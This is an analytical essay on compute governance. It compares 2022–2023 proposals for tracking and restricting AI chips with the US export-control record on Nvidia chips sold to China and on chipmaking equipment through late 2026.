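# Compute governance proposals of 2022–2023 and how the export-control record bore them out

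## What was proposed in 2022 and 2023, and how it can be scored

Compute governance is the attempt to influence how artificial intelligence develops through the computing power, or compute, that AI models need. A government can restrict who buys the specialised chips, track where the chips are, make cloud companies check who rents them, or place legal duties on any developer whose model took more than a set number of calculations to train. The United States took a first large step in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Over the following year, researchers at a few think tanks and nonprofits published proposals to enforce that policy better or to use compute for other ends, chiefly safety. By December 2026, export controls had produced a four-year record to compare the proposals with.

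### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Training a language model means running text through it and repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, and most of that arithmetic can be done at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that parallel chips are far more effective for such work than the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of GPUs for data centres, and its H100, released in 2022, was the leading chip when most of the proposals appeared.

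Computing work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, lists the H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second at the low 8-bit precision common in AI work. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for large models at 10^26 operations. A single H100 running at its listed speed would take about 1,600 years to perform that many, and ten thousand could in theory do it in about two months. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, which is also why developers put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

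Developers go to this trouble because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers use the term "scaling law" for the pattern in which a model's errors at its training task, such as predicting the next word, fall smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months and had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Most of the growth therefore came from developers spending more money on more chips, which gives governments a reason to track how many chips someone has.

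Since companies use many different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. On this measure, OpenAI went from about 103,000 in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 amount to about 20 million. The unit's weakness is that it counts only peak arithmetic speed. Chips can improve at running finished models by much more than their raw speed suggests, as Bogaart, Mantell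 and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The firm that uses a chip is often not the firm that possesses it, so a rule about possession can fail to cover the user at all.

### Why compute looked governable

In February 2024, slightly after the proposals, Sastry and eighteen co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, published the fullest case for compute as a point of control. They brought together reasoning that the 2023 papers had mostly assumed. They compared compute with the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found that it has four properties that the others lack or have to a lesser degree.

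Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and data centres for such clusters can cost billions of dollars and need permits and a large allocation of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do the same with an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

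The last property is a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over these companies could apply rules to nearly every advanced AI chip without regulating thousands of buyers.

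Sastry and colleagues saw three uses for compute governance. Governments could gain visibility into who is building what. They could change the allocation of compute, for instance by subsidising academics or cutting off an adversary. And they could enforce rules by denying chips to developers who break them.

The argument is stronger for large clusters than for single chips. A building that uses as much power as a town is hard to hide, but a crate of GPUs is small, valuable and easy to put on a plane, and export controls have to cover such shipments. Excludability has a similar weakness, because it gives control over a chip to whoever possesses it, including a smuggler. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that even a visible data centre does not reveal what its customers are training, and that the concentration of the supply chain could change over time.

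It is also unclear how long compute will stay scarce enough to matter. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given level of ability, and some specialised models never needed much. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gave the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. The paper argued that the most capable models at any moment would still come from a few developers with very large amounts of compute, as long as scaling kept improving models. That argument addresses dangers from the leading models, but it is less useful for dangers that arise at a fixed level of ability, which ever cheaper hardware will eventually reach.

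### BIS and export licences

Most of the proposals depended on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the country's export controls. Its main instrument is the export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item. How restrictive a licence requirement is depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of approval", it grants most of them and mainly gains information. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses them.

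The licence requirement can depend on the item, the destination, the buyer or the use. A recent example based on use is the rule BIS (2026) issued in November 2026 on remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is now required for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in Country Group D:5. This is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

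Such rules are harder to enforce than to write. The main worry is diversion, where a controlled chip goes to a buyer or country other than the one declared. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported that BIS made about 1,000 checks on foreign buyers in 2021, across all controlled goods. Nine in ten took place after the goods had shipped. BIS also had no reliable way of knowing where AI chips were supposed to be.

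### Who proposed what

The broadest list was *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023). Luke Muehlhauser worked at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of Anthropic, but wrote in a personal capacity. He said that the United States generally over-regulates, but he considered AI an exception because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

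Five of the twelve ideas work through compute, at least in part:

- export controls on AI models themselves, above some level of capability or training compute;
- security features on advanced chips, which could verify compliance, limit how the chips are used or even shut them down remotely;
- tracking of advanced chips, with a licence for anyone who brings large numbers of them together;
- a licence to develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones;
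- a means of rapidly shutting down large clusters and training runs.

The other seven were stricter information security for frontier models, safety testing with an independent auditor, public funding for certain kinds of safety research, public funding for defensive information security, an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and clearer liability for developers.

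Muehlhauser deliberately left export controls on chips off the list. In a footnote, he writes that the existing controls have "both pros and cons" and may be a necessary complement to some of the other ideas. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment, for example, help to keep the world on a single supply chain, to which governments can attach safety measures later. He also weakly opposes subsidies for American chip factories, since they might bring powerful AI sooner. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had been much more positive about controls, judging chipmaking equipment likely to be a highly effective point of control. Its stated concern was that democracies might lose their lead in AI, while Muehlhauser's was existential risk. People who want the United States to win a race and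 people who want the race to slow down can both support tracking chips, so it would be a mistake to count them as one camp that favoured the October 2022 controls.

In July 2023 four researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, answered a request for information from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their submission was closer to a programme for government. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, made four recommendations about compute:

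- BIS should get a larger budget and better tools to enforce the October 2022 controls, and a registry of chips with random checks could help against smuggling;
- frontier developers should have to report training runs above a certain threshold, perhaps after a voluntary pilot;
- compute providers should have to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a duty borrowed from banking, on very large purchases of compute;
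- companies that want more compute should face more review, which the authors called "more compute, more responsibility".

They also wanted frontier developers to assess their models' risks, let outside experts examine the models, follow shared guidelines on release, monitor for new risks afterwards and meet cybersecurity standards. They thought a licence might become necessary for releasing a model, and perhaps even for developing one, but were unsure whether the next generation of models would warrant it.

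In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a longer paper from the same month, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 co-authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks (2023) explained the reasoning behind those duties. They asked for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what is happening, and a way to secure compliance, possibly through licences. They proposed compute as a first, rough way to identify the models that the rules should cover. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation.

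Three papers from October 2023 dealt with gaps in the export controls. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated how many chips smugglers could move. They made six recommendations but had high confidence in only two, a chip registry and more money for BIS. Grunewald then joined Tim Fist of CNAS on the working paper about smuggling, which builds on the earlier report, according to IAPS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. CNAS proposed a pilot registry with random inspections, a licence or reporting duty for high-volume exports, checks by Southeast Asian governments on buyers in their own countries, and about $57 million a year in extra funding for BIS.

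The controls still did not cover cloud computing, so a Chinese company could legally rent the chips it could not buy. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers verify customers who use compute above a threshold, keep records on them and report high-risk customers to the government. It advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after export.

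These proposals came from a fairly small group of people. Heim and Anderljung both signed the GovAI submission and worked on the 2024 paper with Sastry, as did Egan. Fist and Schuett co-wrote the paper on frontier regulation. When several of these documents recommend a registry or customer checks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had written them.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Muehlhauser's list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and attacked it. He took the idea of security features on chips for a plan to put all computers under surveillance, and predicted that it would drive a lot of activity underground. Sastry and colleagues collected objections from other critics, who said that licences for large amounts of compute would shut out new competitors, centralise power and let big companies capture their regulator.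 Critics of the export controls said that the controls would cost American and allied companies sales and push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Sastry and colleagues themselves warned that a regulator would become a target for spies if companies had to disclose sensitive details about their compute to it.

### Four questions for each proposal

Each proposal can be scored on whether a government adopted it, whether anyone enforced it, whether it worked as predicted, and whether the objections to it came true.

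A government can adopt a proposal in part. It can apply the mechanism to different people, publish a draft rule and never finish it, or issue a rule and withdraw it. The fairest test is whether a binding rule with the same mechanism took effect. Whether a proposal inspired the rule is a separate question and much harder to answer. For example, Microsoft had called for customer checks before Egan and Heim did, and a bill against Chinese cloud access was already in Congress in July 2023.

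Enforcement needs a separate question because an unenforced rule mostly provides evidence about the agency in charge of it. Enforcement can be judged by inspections, prosecutions, penalties and staff.

Answering the third question means judging authors by what they wrote, which was often hedged. Grunewald and Aird's forecast for 2025, for example, applied only if people linked to the Chinese state set out to smuggle chips on a large scale and the United States added no new countermeasures. Comparing their number with the number of chips smuggled means little until one has checked both conditions. It is also hard to establish what caused an outcome. Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. One would expect a gap like that if the controls worked, but also if American companies simply spent far more.

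Some objections to a proposal can prove correct even if it is never adopted. For example, better algorithms can make a fixed compute threshold outdated whether or not the threshold becomes law. But the claim that licensing protects large companies can be checked only once a licensing system exists.

For the same reason, a proposal that no government tried cannot count as a failure or a success. Suppose that BIS never builds a chip registry and smugglers move thousands of chips. The smuggling would be good evidence that the proposal was right about the problem, but it would not show whether a registry would have caught the smugglers or whether false paperwork would have defeated it. The proposal should be scored "untested", which is also how Sastry and colleagues described many compute proposals in early 2024. Rejection is still some evidence about politics and about how ready an idea was.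 Muehlhauser wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, none of the twelve was detailed enough to implement immediately.

Partial adoption is harder to score. Muehlhauser warned that without chip tracking and cluster licences, developers could use undeclared compute, making other parts of the system "moot". If a government requires developers to report large training runs but does not track chips, and misses a run on hardware it didn't know about, it has tested only part of the design, and how far the failure should count against the whole is a judgement call.

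## Denying China advanced chips by a performance limit

Much of what researchers proposed in 2023 was meant to make an existing performance limit work. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above thresholds set by BIS, and BIS normally refused. Nvidia twice designed chips that fell just under the limit. In 2025 the US government began to allow sales above it, partly as a result of trade talks with Beijing. By November 2026 hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not let them in.

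### How the October 2022 rule defined a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule mainly on military grounds. The preamble to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists the uses the bureau wanted to hinder, including faster military decisions, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. The limit nonetheless applied to every buyer in China, including ordinary internet companies.

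Gregory Allen, who directed work on AI governance at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained why in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published within days of the rule. Narrower bans had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university kept getting them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. China also had a policy of sharing commercial technology with its armed forces. Allen thought the Biden administration had given up on separating civilian buyers from military ones.

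The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operated on, had to be at least 4,800. That is 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit ones, so a designer could not avoid the limit by quoting the speed at a different precision. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This rate counted traffic in both directions over all of the chip's connections except those to its memory, according to the law firm Covington's *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing* (2022).

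The limit included a link-speed (interconnect) threshold to separate data-centre chips from the rest. A chip with slow links can be excellent in a games console but a poor choice for a training cluster, where chips constantly exchange results. Allen approved of this targeting because it let China keep buying powerful chips for individual computers.

BIS seems to have based both thresholds on Nvidia's A100, the company's leading data-centre chip before the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

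### What Allen expected

Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". The chip limit was one of four measures. The other three cut China off from chip-design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment. According to Allen, the administration meant to keep the performance limit constant while chips elsewhere improved, so China's disadvantage would grow every year without further action.

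Critics had already objected when the US government told Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, to stop these sales in September 2022. They argued that Chinese designers could not win customers because their chips were worse than Nvidia's, and could not improve their chips without customers, which a ban would give them. One estimate put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China at 95%, so a lot of revenue could move to Chinese designers. Nvidia's hold on the market also came from CUDA, the software most AI programmers had built on, and a ban would give Chinese companies a strong reason to fund an alternative.

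Allen thought this reasoning was sound but incomplete. Chinese designers would have nowhere to make competitive chips, since the rule also stopped foreign factories from producing them and kept the best equipment out of Chinese factories. The case for the chip limit therefore depended on the equipment controls.

Allen also pointed to gaps in the rule and its enforcement. The rule didn't cover Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese cloud company could buy 10% more chips than its foreign data centres needed and smuggle the extra chips into China. BIS was slow to add companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, whereas a buyer could set up a new shell company in days or weeks. Congress had also given BIS little new money for a much harder job.

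### The A800 and H800

Nvidia got round the first version of the limit legally, by designing chips with slower links. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed, with the processing power of an H100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. A chip needed a licence only if it met the conditions for both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia could sell both chips freely in China, even though the H800 had more than three times the processing power named in the rule.

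For about a year, the rule denied China very little except faster links between chips. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips communicate less, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

### TPP and performance density

BIS closed this route in October 2023. According to the National Law Review's summary, the new rule dropped the interconnect condition and kept the old processing limit, so a chip could be controlled for its processing power alone. The rule called the old product of speed and bit length "total processing performance" (TPP).

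If TPP were the only limit, a designer could make smaller chips, each under the limit, and a customer could buy more of them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same and it would still need a licence.

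The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set two tiers. A chip is in the upper tier if

- its TPP is 4,800 or more, or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

A data-centre chip below that is still in the lower tier if

- its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is between 3.2 and 5.92.

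Both tiers needed a licence for China, though for the lower one BIS offered an exception to sellers who notified it in advance.

Where a chip falls depends on its TPP and its density. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 19.4. The table gives both figures for the other chips, using Nvidia's published speeds for ordinary (dense) calculations.

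| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 limit? | Under the 2023 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
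| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The A100 again sits just above the upper limits, at 4,992 against 4,800 and 6.04 against 5.92.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after this rule, and the chip meets none of the four conditions. Its TPP of 2,368 is far below 4,800 and about 1% below 2,400, so it misses the first condition in each tier. The other two apply from a TPP of 1,600 upwards, but only to chips with a density of at least 3.2 or 5.92, and the H20's is 2.9. To stay under 3.2 with that much processing power, a chip has to cover at least 740 square millimetres. Nvidia did this by disabling most of the arithmetic units on a full-size H100. The density rule partly worked, because Chinese buyers got only about 15% of an H100's processing power from the same amount of expensive silicon.

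But neither TPP nor density accounts for memory. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350, and it kept the full-speed links that the A800 and H800 had lost. To generate each new word, a language model reads its billions of stored numbers but does fairly little arithmetic on each one, so memory speed often matters more than processor speed. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running finished models.

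The new limit also caught products that the old one had deliberately spared. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300, needed a licence once the interconnect condition was gone. In another respect the rule did what Allen had wanted, by extending the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country, wherever they operate.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

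In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around the limit, she would control it "the very next day". The control on the H20 came sixteen months later, in April 2025, when the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order, and it warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in losses on inventory and purchase commitments.

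The ban lasted three months, during which smuggling grew. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, gave two public explanations. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also said the administration had made the sales part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American factories need and China mostly produces. In August Trump added a price of 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

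Chinese officials then urged companies not to buy the H20. At the end of July 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of access, which Nvidia denied. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Within seven months, the H20 had been banned and made legal again, but hardly anyone was buying it by the end. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that H20 sales for the quarter had come to about $50 million.

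### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much larger concession. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and almost seven times the H20's.

BIS turned the decision into a rule the next month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS would judge license applications but kept the definition of a controlled chip. For chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP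 of about 20,900, so BIS had again set a limit close to a particular product's performance, this time so that the product would fall below it. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remained under the presumption of denial.

An applicant had to certify, among other things, that

- sales to China would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers;
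- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample of each shipment before it left the country;
- the buyer would have physical security and would check its own cloud customers.

The volume cap limits China's purchases of a given chip to a third of the combined Chinese and American total. It sets no absolute number, so China's allowance grows with American purchases.

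The easier review covered only chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and shipments directly from there to China still faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore had to send the chips through the United States, where the laboratory could test them and the government could collect a 25% tariff.

### Approvals, deliveries and the halt

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data, which are usually confidential. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Since an H200 is as fast as an H100, the approved chips amount to at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, around half of what OpenAI was using in 2025. About 272,000 of the approved chips were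 for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. The committee also alleged in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that Nvidia had asked to sell through possible fronts for smuggling.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, objected that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. That share is correct for approvals, but the data don't show what was shipped. The Commerce Department replied that its rule imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants.

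Deliveries were far smaller. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Chinese restrictions were the cause. By August Beijing was admitting limited numbers case by case, and most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November Reuters sources said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so any licensed chips stored there had already passed the American control and were held up only by Beijing's.

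On 17 November, Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before Kress's statement, and the scandal around Huang's departure had revived calls in Washington for a harder line. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing's restrictions could explain the halt just as well.

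The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, which fits the reports that several companies had about 10,000 each. If the $2.4 billion had covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost an implausibly low $4,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the Hong Kong estimate, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high. Either way, the number of H200s in use in mainland China was probably a small fraction of the number approved.

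### The affiliates rule

Trade talks also affected a control unrelated to chip performance. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any firm at least half owned by them. This "affiliates rule" partly addressed Allen's complaint about shell companies, since BIS would no longer have to find and list each subsidiary. It could still miss a front company with hidden or unrelated owners.

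The rule was in force for about six weeks. Under the truce that followed the Trump–Xi summit, the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended new export controls on rare earths. The rule was due to take effect again when the suspension ended on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

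DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connected the extension to the truce, and China's actions support this. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on certain American companies, also by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who tied the move to the latest round of trade talks. The two extensions look like an exchange because they are the same length and start at the same time. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule has not been repealed but is not in effect.

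### Whether selling keeps China dependent

Huang made the most forceful commercial case for selling. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lutnick made the strategic case, which the critics of 2022 had anticipated. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, the argument goes, they will keep writing software for them, and Chinese chipmakers will lack the customers and revenue they need to catch up. The argument for denial is that every chip sold helps a Chinese developer train or run better models now, whatever it does to Huawei's sales later.

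Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips in 2026, which supports the first half of the argument for selling. By the end of October an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to the AsiaOne report on the stockpile. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the limit, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter, although the orders may not all be delivered. The orders also mean that four years after the A800, buyers were still making up for weaker chips by ordering more of them.

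The second half of the argument has held up poorly, because it assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent. Beijing seems to share Lutnick's theory and to have rationed imports because of it. In July 2026 officials told companies that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models. China would get American chips for the work where its own are weakest, and Chinese chipmakers would keep the rest of the market, which is a bad result for Americans who hoped that sales would slow those chipmakers down.

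In defence of the sellers, their policy was never fairly tested. By the time Washington offered the H200, it had banned the A100, the A800 and the H20 in turn, which gave Chinese officials good reason to conclude that American supply was unreliable. Perhaps steady sales from 2022 onwards would have kept Chinese companies on CUDA and made Beijing less anxious. I doubt the effect would have been large, because China was already subsidising domestic alternatives in 2022, as Allen noted at the time, but I can't rule it out from the record.

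Chips were scarce in China in 2026, but much of the scarcity came from Beijing's decisions and rising demand, so supporters of denial cannot cite the high prices as proof that the American limit was working. The prices are better evidence of how much Chinese developers valued the chips, which does strengthen the case against selling them.

### Whether anyone foresaw the bargaining

The problems Allen listed included smuggling, shell companies, a weak BIS and reluctant allies, but not the possibility that a later president would trade the controls away. The diplomacy Allen had in mind was with Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, whose help the United States needed to keep the controls tight. Allen described American control of chip technology as a form of power and thought the administration was using some of it to preserve the American lead, whereas a different administration used it three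 years later to obtain magnets.

The 2023 proposals largely took the controls as given and tried to make them harder to evade. Grunewald and Aird's forecast allowed for new countermeasures that would have made the policy tougher. Better enforcement does not prevent sales that a government decides to approve.

In hindsight, the legal form of the controls made them easy to relax. Allen described the 2022 rule as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban. The ban rested only on BIS's policy of refusing licence applications, which BIS can change without Congress, advance notice or public comment. It did so in January 2026 without changing the technical definition its engineers had carefully written. A limit set by statute would have been harder to bargain away, but also slower to correct when Nvidia designed the A800.

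### Verdict

The United States had adopted the performance limit before most of the proposals appeared, and tightened it in 2023. The limit is still in force for the newest chips, but since January 2026 companies have been able to get licences for chips well above it. Smuggling aside, enforcement worked on Nvidia's direct sales, since the company redesigned its products each time or stopped selling them.

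The limit worked only partly as Allen had expected. It kept the best chips out of legal trade with China, but the H800 made it nearly useless for restricting training until late 2023. The United States later licensed H200 sales, abandoning the plan to hold the limit constant while China fell behind. Critics were right that the controls would push Beijing towards Chinese suppliers, or at least would not stop it from turning to them. Those suppliers' ability to replace Nvidia then depended on the equipment they could buy.

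## Restricting chipmaking equipment, and the chips China made

The October 2022 rule restricted finished chips and also the machines, parts and expertise needed to make them. Four years later, China makes AI chips. Huawei designs the leading ones, but its Chinese manufacturer mainly uses a generation of technology that TSMC introduced in 2018. In 2026 a memory shortage also limited how many chips Huawei could finish.

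### Lithography, yield and memory

A factory builds a chip's circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then remove or add material along the pattern. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5.

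Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a length, such as 7 nanometres. The number no longer matches any part of the chip, but a smaller one means that more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit into the same area. A factory without EUV can still reach 7 nanometres by printing a layer in several slightly offset passes, as TSMC did in 2018. Each extra pass takes time on an expensive machine and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, so going below 7 nanometres without EUV is slow, costly and prone to defects.

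Defects lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple model the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 80% for a phone chip of 1.1 square centimetres and about 25% for an AI chip of 7 square centimetres. Designers can rescue some faulty AI chips by switching off the broken parts. Even so, a factory may make phone chips well for years before it can make AI chips cheaply.

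A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. An AI chip needs memory next to its processor dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, combines two processor dies with eight stacks of HBM, so Huawei cannot sell the chip without HBM even if it has the processor dies.

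### What the United States and its allies restricted

The October 2022 rule required a licence for equipment going to any Chinese factory that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with similar limits for memory factories. Americans also needed a licence to support such a factory, even if they only serviced its machines. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says the Biden administration hoped to go beyond slowing China down and force its chipmakers to close their advanced production lines, or convert them to older technology, by cutting off spare parts, software updates and maintenance.

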